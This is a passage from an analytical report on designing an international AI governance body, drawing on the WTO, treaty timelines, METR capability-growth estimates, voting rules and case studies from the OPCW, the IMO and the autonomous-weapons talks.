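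Talks on the rest of the organisation cover decision-making, basic principles such as non-discrimination, development, and unfair competition. The secretariat's account is fairly upbeat, and WTO (2026) describes a shift towards more substantive discussion. Trade β Blog is much gloomier and describes members as mainly keeping the talks going until the political situation changes. Members are aiming for some kind of outcome at a ministerial conference in 2028.

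### Does the institution create power or record it?

The WTO may have created power that no member had before, or it may only have reflected American power, a doubt Cihon and colleagues raised about their own examples. If it created power, it should sometimes make the United States do things it would rather not do, and it should keep working if the United States turns against it. Neither should happen for long if the WTO only reflected American power.

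There is some good evidence for the first reading. The United States changed its shrimp rules after losing a case. It had been lukewarm about an appeals stage, which Canada, the EU and Japan wanted more, and it expected governments to appeal only in extraordinary cases. But governments soon appealed most of the rulings they lost, and the Appellate Body became something close to a world trade court, which the United States, its most powerful backer, had not planned. Pelc sees the MPIA as a sign that institutions can survive even deliberate sabotage by the state that did most to build them.

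The blockade supports the second reading, because one state has kept the court closed for seven years against the wishes of most members. The effect of retaliation also depends on the size of the retaliating state's economy. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005 and later got permission to retaliate, but it was still seeking a settlement years later. Its market is too small for retaliation to hurt the United States much.

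The MPIA is also less independent of powerful states than it looks. Its members include the EU, China and Japan, and the EU has backed it with a threat to retaliate on its own, which Pelc considers illegal under WTO rules. The EU tried a different workaround after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions. It set up a payment channel that avoided the dollar, but the channel failed, largely because European banks were afraid of provoking the United States.

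On balance, the WTO seems to have achieved some things that states could not have achieved alone. It got a country as powerful as the United States to adjust its policy on shrimp, and it gave smaller countries a hearing they would not otherwise have had. But its authority over the United States lasted only as long as American governments thought the system was worth losing an occasional case.

The leading AI companies and most of the computing capacity are in a few states, chiefly the United States and China. Neither signed the September call to explore an international institution. If institutions create power, the signatories could reasonably start without them. The new body could develop trusted tests for frontier models, and its members could require companies to pass them before selling in their markets. Companies would begin to design their models to meet those tests, and their governments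 might join later to have a say in the rules.

If institutions mostly reflect the power states already have, the body would have only the influence of its members, such as control over access to their markets. It could write good tests, but it could not inspect a data centre in a country that refused. Diplomats would therefore do better to seek an agreement between the American and Chinese governments first, then design the institution around it.

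The WTO's record supports the first plan less than the MPIA's success might suggest. Trade is spread over many countries, so a group with 60% of it can gain a lot by applying rules among its members. Frontier AI is much more concentrated. Governments with few of the leading companies between them can't achieve much by regulating each other, and would need some power over companies abroad.

### The risk of a body that is too strong

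An AI body with real authority might be effective and still misuse that authority. If it licensed the training of frontier models, it could protect established companies from new competitors. A state that dominated the body could use safety rules to hold back rivals, or use inspections to learn their secrets.

The same worry came up when the WTO began. Allan Wolff, a former American trade official, told the Senate in 1995 that the new system had "no checks and balances", since members would find it nearly impossible to correct a bad ruling that had survived appeal. Environmental groups objected to the same power because they didn't want trade specialists deciding how far a country could go to protect dolphins.

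One possible check is judicial review, in which a court can strike down a body's decisions. The UN Security Council used to freeze the assets of suspected terrorist financiers without letting them challenge the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the measures that applied one of these freezes in Europe, and the following year the Council created an ombudsperson's office to review requests for removal from the list. An AI company that lost a licence, or a state accused of breaking the rules, would need a similar way to challenge the decision. Any court that reviews the body's decisions has to be independent of it, which is hard to arrange if the same governments appoint both.

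Balanced boards are meant to stop one group of states from taking over. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries, has 12 board members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones. An AI body could divide its board seats between states that host frontier companies and states that don't. This would make it harder for either side to dominate, but it would also give each side more opportunities to block decisions.

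A narrow mandate limits the power that an international body can misuse. Cihon and colleagues favour a powerful body with a "manageable mandate", and one that only tested frontier models for a few severe dangers would fit that description. But it would have fewer issues to bargain over and less to offer states that join, and the WTO gets some of its authority from having many issues to bargain over and benefits to offer members. Someone must also enforce the mandate's limits. Under WTO rules, dispute rulings cannot add to members' obligations, but the United States accuses the Appellate Body of making rulings that do.

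Other organisations can check a single body from outside. Eckersley describes proposals for a world environment organisation to counterbalance the WTO, and for bodies such as the International Labour Organization to challenge its proposals. She doubts that states unwilling to reform the WTO from within would create a rival to it. For AI, such a check would mean less centralisation, because other bodies would need to keep some authority.

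The Appellate Body did face one strong check, because any government could block appointments to it. The United States could therefore shut down the whole court over rulings it disliked, but it could not correct individual rulings. A rule that let a large majority of governments overturn a single decision might have addressed some of the American complaints with much less damage.

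## How long it takes to set up a treaty body

The WTO gets its authority from agreements that took governments more than eight years to negotiate and bring into force. Other treaties have taken from half a year to more than a decade. The stage that causes the delay also varies, and some stages are much easier to shorten than others.

The table shows the number of months from the decision to negotiate. Where governments made no such decision, the count starts when talks opened (1947) or at the first public proposal (the IAEA and the World AI Cooperation Organization).

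| Agreement | Mandate to text | Text to signature | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 tariff talks (GATT) | 7 months (April to October 1947) | Same day | Never; provisional from January 1948 |
| IAEA statute | 34 months (December 1953 to October 1956) | 3 days | 9 months (July 1957) |
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | 4 months (May to September 1986) | Same day | 1 month (October 1986) |
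| Uruguay Round (WTO) | 87 months (September 1986 to December 1993) | 4 months (April 1994) | 9 months (January 1995) |
| Kyoto Protocol | 32 months (April 1995 to December 1997) | 3 months (March 1998) | 83 months (February 2005) |
| High Seas Treaty | 96 months (June 2015 to June 2023) | 3 months (September 2023) | 28 months (January 2026) |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 12 months to signature (July 2025 to July 2026) | Included in the 12 months | Pending; needs three ratifications |

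Cihon and colleagues say the 1947 trade talks took 8 months and involved 19 countries, while the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, took 91 months and involved 125 parties. But the 1947 talks in Geneva lasted a little under seven months, and the usual count is 23 countries. The 91 months include the four months between the end of bargaining and the signing in Marrakesh.

Work on some of these treaties began years before formal negotiations. Trade ministers first tried to launch a new round of talks in 1982. In 2004, the UN set up a working group on marine life in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's control, and took another eleven years to decide that there should be a treaty.

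The High Seas Treaty moved quickly once it was open for signature. *The high seas biodiversity treaty* (Cremers, Rochette and Gordon, 2025) cites an average of four years from signature to entry into force for recent environmental agreements, and about twice that for ocean agreements. The Kyoto Protocol took nearly seven years.

A treaty can enter into force before its governing body is ready to do its job. After the High Seas Treaty entered into force, its members still had to set up a scientific committee before they could create protected areas. The IAEA opened in 1957, but most of its present inspection system came after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

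The setup of the World AI Cooperation Organization looks very fast by comparison. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify.

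That speed is a poor guide to how long it would take to set up a regulator, because it comes partly from how little the founding agreement requires. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that the organisation could start work with only three members, and that its future would be in doubt if few others followed. The agreement is mostly about cooperation and sets no limits on what members may build. One government also drove the whole project.

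### What slows negotiations

More parties means more relationships to settle. Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so there were 171 pairs among the 19 countries in the 1947 talks and 7,750 among the 125 in the Uruguay Round. The Uruguay Round had 45 times as many pairs but took only about 11 times as long. Countries can reduce the number of relationships to settle by bargaining in groups, as a set of farm exporters called the Cairns Group did in the Uruguay Round.

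The longer talks also cut tariffs by less per month. Cihon and colleagues report that the 1947 talks cut tariffs by 26% and the Uruguay Round by 38%. But the 1947 talks were mainly about tariffs on goods, while the Uruguay Round also covered services, patents, textiles, farm subsidies and a new system for settling disputes. So it's unclear how much of the difference came from having more countries and how much from having more to discuss.

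Cihon and colleagues took the other two causes, unequal stakes and unequal knowledge, from a 2001 article on technology and international law by the legal scholar Colin Picker. A state with a strong lead has the most to lose from limits and can do well without an agreement, so it has little reason to hurry. If only companies know what a rule would cost, negotiators have to trust them or spend time finding out.

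Unequal stakes don't always cause delay, and a lopsided distribution of power can even speed up negotiations when the leading states want a deal. In the 1950s the United States was far ahead in civilian nuclear technology and wanted an international agency. It drafted the IAEA's statute with a small group of mostly Western nuclear and uranium-producing states, then brought in the Soviet Union and others. A conference of 81 states approved the statute after about a month.

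All three conditions apply to AI, though the number of parties depends on the forum. A negotiation open to the whole UN would be large, as the UN's July 2026 dialogue was. The stakes are very unequal because most of the leading companies are in the United States and China, which disagree about the purpose of governance. At the July dialogue, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

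There is also good evidence that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but a negotiator setting a threshold for dangerous progress would badly want the evidence. Disclosing it wouldn't be enough to set the threshold, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

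### How far AI moves during the talks

If talks last *T* months and some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, then by the end of the talks the measure has grown by a factor of:

2^(*T*/*d*)

METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon". Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, then estimate the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

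METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times, depending on which models the researchers include. The growth factors below follow from them.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 91 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | About 18,000 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | About 2.3 million times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | About 2.3 billion times |

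The middle row is close to the four-month doubling time that press reports usually give. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would grow to about 37 hours, or roughly a working week, while delegates negotiated for a year.

The 91-month column shows only that negotiators who need seven years can't know what they will be regulating at the end. It isn't a forecast, because it would take the horizon to about 6,000 years of full-time work, and nobody could time a human on a task that long. The result is also extremely sensitive to the doubling time, and an error of 10% changes it by a factor of about four or five.

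The shorter calculation is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

The time horizon leaves out a lot that matters for a treaty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several limits:

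- The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
- They are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer aims.
- The human times are those of a skilled newcomer, so someone who already knows the project would often be faster.
- The headline figure is for 50% success, which is too low for most work that people rely on.

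METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR's update found continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that need judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

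Figures from inside companies are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart, at 80% success, are 33 times the task length that OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. If these ratios stayed fixed, the growth factor would be the same, because both numbers would double at the same rate. But Naam finds that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, task length would grow less during a year of talks than the table suggests.

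The time horizon also doesn't measure danger, and some rules stay useful as it grows. A duty to report serious incidents would make as much sense after a year of talks as before, while a limit tied to a particular test score might be useless by then.

### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told nobody abroad, and other countries learned of the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. States adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force on 27 October.

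This was possible partly because the IAEA already had members, lawyers and a meeting place, so its board could ask experts to write a draft. The experts needed only about four weeks that summer, in part because the agency had published guidelines on the same subject the year before. It also helped that the Soviet Union wanted to repair its reputation and that Mikhail Gorbachev had publicly called for an early-warning system in May.

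The duty was also narrow and easy to meet. A state has to notify the agency and the countries at risk when an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border, and supply basic facts such as the time and place. It doesn't have to make its reactors safer. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily, so the nuclear powers gave up very little.

The final clauses saved more time. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and a state could consent by signing, without ratifying it later. Three did so on the first day, and the convention took effect 30 days later.

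Rules on the safety of the power plants themselves took far longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the accident. The same agency hosted the talks on both conventions. The second required more of governments because it covered how they license and supervise their own reactors, but it still contained no penalties.

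The nearest equivalent for AI would be a duty to report serious incidents, and the signatories of the September call already want to share information about these. But no international organisation has the standing in AI that the IAEA had in nuclear safety in 1986. An accident inside an AI company may also leave no trace that a foreign government could detect, whereas in 1986 radiation drifted to Sweden, where instruments detected it before the Soviet Union had reported the accident.

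### Applying a treaty before ratification

Governments can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally, following some or all of it before it enters into force. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree on it some other way. The notification convention has such a clause, so a state that needed its parliament's approval could start following the rules on the day it signed.

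In 1947 governments meant GATT to be a stopgap until they could set up an International Trade Organization with much wider powers. Eight of them began applying GATT provisionally on 1 January 1948. The US Congress never approved the larger organisation, and the Truman administration gave up on it in 1950. GATT stayed provisional for 47 years and governed several rounds of tariff cuts before the WTO replaced it.

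Applying GATT provisionally meant a weaker commitment. Governments applied much of it only as far as their existing laws allowed, and any of them could leave on 60 days' notice. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can normally end provisional application of a treaty by telling the others that it doesn't intend to join.

Provisional application can still have serious legal effects. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ruled that Russia had been bound provisionally and owed the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion. This case may make governments more careful about agreeing to provisional application.

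States can also start building the institution before the treaty enters into force. Cremers and colleagues describe how a preparatory commission worked on the High Seas Treaty's committees, finances and information-sharing system during that period. An AI body could similarly hire testers and agree on methods, but it would have no right to enter a company's premises until a binding agreement, provisional or otherwise, gave it one.

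### Informal agreements

Governments can avoid ratification by making political promises. The G7 launched a process on advanced AI in May 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct for developers that October. Britain announced its AI safety summit in June 2023, and 28 countries and the EU issued a joint declaration at Bletchley on 1 November. Cihon and colleagues expected decentralised efforts to be quicker where they relied on informal institutions with few, like-minded members.

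The UN also set up its two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, without a treaty. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create them and settled the terms in a resolution on 26 August 2025. The dialogue first met in July 2026, 22 months after the initial agreement. Nearly all the world's states were involved, but neither body can make binding rules.

A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, began studying the idea of an AI treaty in 2019, and another started drafting it in 2022, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database, but it needs five ratifications to take effect.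 ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, concludes that the convention's value will depend on ratifications from outside Europe.

The informal agreements were much faster, but a G7 member or company that ignores the code breaks no law. Treaties can be weak too, so the difference is smaller than it seems. Canada, for example, left Kyoto with a year's notice. But a treaty usually has to pass through national law, which makes it harder for a later government to undo than a summit declaration, which it can drop without telling anyone.

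### Whether centralisation is to blame

The slow cases don't prove that central bodies are slow, because the governments involved may have disagreed for just as long in any other format.

The two nuclear conventions support that view. The IAEA hosted both, so the format was much the same, but the treaty with the more demanding subject took years longer. The talks on autonomous weapons are further evidence. Governments held them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had existed since 1980, so they didn't have to spend time founding a new body. The talks began in 2014, and ten years later there was still no treaty.

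The Uruguay Round gives some support to the opposite view. Its agreements came as a package, so none could be final until all were. Ministers had planned to finish in December 1990, but their meeting collapsed, mainly because the United States and the European Community could not agree on farm subsidies. A draft of the whole package was nearly complete by the end of 1991, but the texts on services, patents and dispute settlement had to wait while the two sides argued over farming. They settled most of that disagreement only in November 1992.

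The two parties would have had that dispute in any forum, but negotiating all the issues as a single package delayed everything else too, and that wider delay was a result of centralisation. Splitting up the package, however, would have taken away some of the WTO's authority.

The time between signature and entry into force depends mostly on choices in the treaty's final clauses. The Kyoto Protocol's threshold was so demanding that it could not take effect until Russia ratified it. The IAEA's statute needed 18 states, including at least three of five named nuclear countries, and was in force within nine months. The World AI Cooperation Organization needs any three states. A low number gets a body started sooner, but it may start without the states that matter most.

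For AI, governments could shorten the last stage quite easily by requiring few ratifications for the treaty to enter into force, or by applying it provisionally. They could shorten the bargaining by starting with a narrow subject, such as incident reports. A body with the right to inspect data centres would probably take much longer under any design, because the United States and China would first have to agree that they want limits. When the World AI Cooperation Organization opened for signature in July 2026, TNW reported that the two governments were still preparing for their first official talks on AI under President Trump.

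## How voting rules speed up or block decisions

Once a treaty body is open, its voting rule determines how many members it takes to block a decision such as updating a technical standard or starting talks on a new treaty.

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member formally objects. Unanimity is slightly stricter because every member must vote yes, so a doubtful government cannot stay silent. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a qualified majority is a larger share, usually two-thirds or three-quarters. Many organisations count only yes and no votes, so each abstention lowers the number of votes needed to win.

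Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mostly on the size of a member's economy. The biggest decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States, with about 16.5%, is the only country that can block them alone.

Some organisations leave many decisions to a small executive board. The IAEA's board has 35 members and decides most questions by simple majority. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Security Council has 15 members, and a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and none against from the five permanent members. Any one of those five can therefore block a decision, as can any seven members together.

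International bodies use majority rules more often than their reputation suggests. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 266 organisations in 2004, of which 44% used majority voting, 18% used weighted voting, and 35% needed unanimity or consensus.

Members of international bodies often avoid voting even when they could. The WTO's founding agreement allows a vote on most matters if consensus fails, but members almost never hold one. In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Gould (2016) coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. Gould argues that this change made decisions more opaque. Without a recorded vote, outsiders can't easily tell which governments gave way.

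### A simple model of agreement

Suppose a body has *n* members, and each independently accepts a proposal with probability *p*. Under consensus, the proposal passes with probability:

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*

The table compares this with the two majority rules, assuming that every member votes yes or no.

| Rule | Fewest members who can block, out of 190 | 20 members, *p* = 0.95 | 190 members, *p* = 0.95 | 190 members, *p* = 0.6 |
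|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 | 36% | 0.006% | Practically zero |
| Two-thirds | 64 | Over 99.9% | Practically certain | About 3% |
| Simple majority | 95 | Over 99.9% | Practically certain | Over 99% |

Consensus gets much harder as membership grows. For 190 members to have even a 50% chance of agreeing, each would need to have about a 99.6% chance of accepting the proposal. Under majority rule, a larger membership mostly makes the result more predictable. A proposal that 95% of members tend to like will almost surely pass, while one that only 60% like will usually fall short of a two-thirds majority.

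Real consensus bodies reach agreement much more often than the model predicts. The WTO, for example, has reached agreements, while the model implies it almost never would. One reason is that many governments follow an ally or a regional group instead of deciding independently. If the 190 members voted as ten blocs, each with a 95% chance of accepting, consensus would succeed about 60% of the time.

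Governments also trade concessions, so a state that dislikes one proposal may let it through in return for help with another. A state that objects alone may have to explain itself to all the others, and small states often prefer to stay silent. This pressure works less well on a great power, as the United States showed when it blocked the WTO's appeals body.

Finally, negotiators change the text. If they weaken a proposal until each member has a 99.9% chance of accepting it, 190 members will reach consensus about 83% of the time. This is a success in the model, although the final text may do very little. A consensus body can therefore look productive while its members agree only on measures that none of them minds.

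### Measured output of 30 organisations

Sommerer and colleagues tested whether voting rules affect how much international organisations decide. They drew a stratified random sample of 30 organisations, half global and half regional, and counted the decisions each one's main body made from 1980 to 2011, using the Security Council for the UN.

The researchers compared each organisation with its own past because raw counts would have been misleading. The EU makes hundreds of decisions a year, and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. Their long-term index compares a year's output, on a logarithmic scale, with the average of all earlier years, while their short-term index uses only the previous three years. They then looked for links between these indexes and the rules in force a year earlier, allowing for fixed differences between organisations, events that affected all of them,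 and other factors such as staff numbers and how similarly the members vote at the UN.

Organisations that moved towards majority voting became more productive in the long run. A shift from the lower to the upper quartile of majority voting was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term productivity index. For comparison, the EU's index rose by 0.04, equivalent to about 120 more decisions, from 2010 to 2011, after a treaty had extended majority voting.

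The short-term results were less encouraging. With more majority voting, output rose in organisations that already used it a lot, but fell at first in those that had mainly relied on consensus. Giving more authority to a secretariat or court was associated with lower output, possibly because governments then spent time supervising that body. Letting companies, scientists and campaign groups take part increased output only where majority voting was common. In consensus bodies it was linked to fewer decisions, presumably because one government could still veto what these groups had helped to draft.

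The number of members had no significant effect in the main models, though it had a positive effect in some alternative versions and a negative one in another. This seems to contradict the *pⁿ* model, but it is a fairly weak test. The method follows changes inside each organisation, and most organisations add only a few members at a time, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if a club of 20 became a body of 190.

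The result on majority voting lost statistical significance when the researchers stopped allowing for events that affected all organisations in the same year. They also counted every decision equally, so a routine resolution counted as much as a major one. The study is reasonable evidence that majority voting produces more decisions, but it doesn't show that those decisions matter more or that states carry them out.

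### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. They agreed on a list of guiding principles in 2019, but not on whether to negotiate binding rules.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to settle that. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted a large majority of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention and had voted yes, they would have passed a two-thirds threshold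 of 86.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia also used procedure, blocking the agenda on the opening Monday and refusing at the end of the week to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

So the delegates replaced the word. A group of government experts now has until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both views are defensible, since the experts now have a text to write but any of the 128 members can still object to it.

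States can get around this veto by moving to a forum that votes. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, to set up its own consultations on these weapons, but the Assembly can't bind anyone. Supporters could also write a treaty without the objectors, as a group of states did with landmines. That would put rules in place sooner, but the United States and Russia, whose weapons are a large part of the problem, probably wouldn't join.

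The consensus rule clearly blocked the negotiating mandate, but it may not have been what prevented effective limits on autonomous weapons. A majority vote would not have made the American or Russian government accept such limits.

### The postponed shipping plan

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can make decisions by vote. Its "net-zero framework" would limit the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping. In April 2025 the plan passed a preliminary vote by 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions.

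Adopting the plan required a two-thirds majority at a special session in October 2025. Before the session, the American government threatened countries that supported the plan with measures such as visa restrictions and port fees. Saudi Arabia then proposed to adjourn for a year. Because this was a procedural motion, it needed only a simple majority. It passed by 57 to 49, so opponents delayed the plan without having to defeat it.

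The next year went no better for its supporters:

- A round of talks that ended in early September 2026 left the plan largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*.
- In late November a working group finished without an agreed text. Japan and Singapore had led informal talks, but some members objected even to formal recognition of a summary of them, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).
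- The IMO had reserved 4 December for resuming the special session. It gave that day to its regular environment committee instead, so there was no vote, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) explains.

The committee did approve a compromise text as a basis for further talks. The original plan had two levels of emission targets, and the price a ship paid would have depended on which it missed. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the new text starts with a single level, which would split into two later. It gives no date for the split and doesn't specify the targets.

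The text would also let a shipping company meet its obligations by investing in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. The company could earn a return on these investments, so it might profit from missing its target. One delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would be the last to benefit, since companies would choose the most profitable projects.

Talks resume in April 2027, and the measures can't start before 2029. Carbon Brief adds that even the weaker version may not get enough votes. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay and warns that seeking consensus could make the plan less ambitious.

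That warning is fair, but consensus-seeking can't be the whole explanation. Most members reportedly still back the original plan, but they may make up less than two-thirds. In October 2025, 49 governments voted against the delay, or 46% of those voting yes or no. Some of the 57 that voted for it may have wanted more time rather than no plan, but the plan's supporters still had good reason to avoid a final vote they could lose.

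The *pⁿ* model also treats each government's chance of saying yes as fixed, but a powerful opponent can lower it with threats, as happened between the two votes of 2025. Under consensus, the United States could have blocked the decision without threatening anyone. Under majority rule, it had to win over or frighten off enough other governments, which it did within six months.

### The vote to name users of chemical weapons

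The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty that bans these weapons. Its inspectors could establish that someone had used chlorine or sarin in Syria's civil war, but they had no mandate to say who. In 2015, the UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017.

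Britain and other governments took the question to the OPCW's full membership, where no state has a veto. Under the treaty, members should seek consensus on matters of substance. If they can't reach it, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and keeps working towards consensus. After that, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide.

In June 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The winning side had 77% of the yes and no votes, but only 42% of the 193 members. If the treaty had required two-thirds of all members, the proposal would have needed 129 votes and failed.

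Russia said the decision went beyond the treaty, and Syria refused to let the new investigation team into the country. The team instead used witnesses, samples, satellite images and other evidence. In April 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Later reports blamed Syrian forces for further attacks and Islamic State for another. In 2021 members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote.

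The vote led to findings that a consensus rule would have prevented, but access improved only after Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024. Its successor has let OPCW experts visit suspected weapons sites. Russia stayed in the organisation but lost its seat on the executive council when it failed to win re-election in 2023.

Majority voting worked better here than it did for the shipping plan, partly because most members only had to authorise and pay for some investigators, whereas a price on emissions would have affected every member's trade. The OPCW also had inspectors on staff who could start on the new task.

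### Why outvoted states comply, or don't

After an international organisation votes, its members still have to carry out the decision. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003 working paper, final version 2006), Maggi and Morelli model a case in which nobody can force members to do so. A state that loses the vote complies only if it expects to gain more from future cooperation than it loses from this one decision.

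In the simplest example, two states consider a joint policy that works only if both carry it out. Each would gain 1 from it, but it would cost one state 0.5 and the other 1.2, leaving the first 0.5 ahead and the second 0.2 behind. Their combined gain of 0.3 makes the policy worth having. Under unanimity, the second state would veto it. If one supporter is enough to pass the policy, the second state has to accept a loss of 0.2 or break the rule.

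Suppose that similar decisions keep coming up, that each state is equally likely to have the low or the high cost every time, and that cheating would end the cooperation for good. Each future decision is then worth 0.2 to a state on average, because the state will usually be on the side that gains. The outvoted state loses the same amount by complying today, so it should comply if it expects at least one more decision on average.

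The full model predicts that majority rule suits organisations that make decisions often and whose members have stable governments and similar interests. It also predicts that payments to the losing side can help persuade it to comply, and that unanimity works better where governments care less about the future, because unanimity never requires a state to act against its own interests.

The model also predicts that organisations will move from unanimity to majority rule and never back. Gould's finding that consensus has spread fits badly with this, unless members kept a vote as a fallback but mostly used consensus in practice.

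The most important assumption for AI is that no state knows in advance which side it will be on. If the second state in the example always had the high cost, it would never gain from a decision and would do better to leave or never join. A government is in this position when it can see that a majority will keep voting to restrict an industry its country leads.

A state that expects to lose votes can also join and demand an opt-out. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to halt commercial whaling. Its treaty exempts members that object to such a decision in time. Norway did, and Norwegian ships still hunt whales commercially. The opt-out kept Norway in the organisation but exempted one of the main countries the ban was meant to restrict.

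If a body with nearly 200 members governed frontier AI by consensus, any government could hold up a safety standard, perhaps to win a concession on an unrelated issue. If the body decided by majority vote, the many states without frontier companies could outvote the United States and China, which would probably refuse to join on those terms. Weighting votes by computing power would reassure those two governments but would also let them stop the rest of the world from restricting their companies.

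Maggi and Morelli's model suggests a compromise that the EU already uses, requiring unanimity for high-stakes questions and majority votes for more technical ones. An AI body could update its testing methods by a two-thirds vote but require American and Chinese consent for limits on training. Members would still argue about which category a question belongs to. Russia made that kind of argument when it said the OPCW had no power to name culprits. In the shipping talks, several delegations claimed that mandatory payments fell outside the treaty the IMO wanted to amend.

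## How a single body can be captured, go out of date or lose its members

An international body can have sensible voting rules and still fail years later. Companies or a powerful government may come to steer its decisions, a problem known as capture. Its rules may stay the same while the technology changes. Or a member may leave, withdrawing money or consent the body needs.

Cihon and colleagues group capture and outdated rules under the term "brittleness." Losing members is a separate problem, because it can happen to a body that is doing its job well.

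### When several bodies are safer than one

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a body has a 20% chance of failing over some period. If three bodies can each do the whole job, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

That is less than 1%, but bodies often fail for the same reason. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of an event that stops all three at once, such as a great power leaving them all. The chance that all three fail is then:

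0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107

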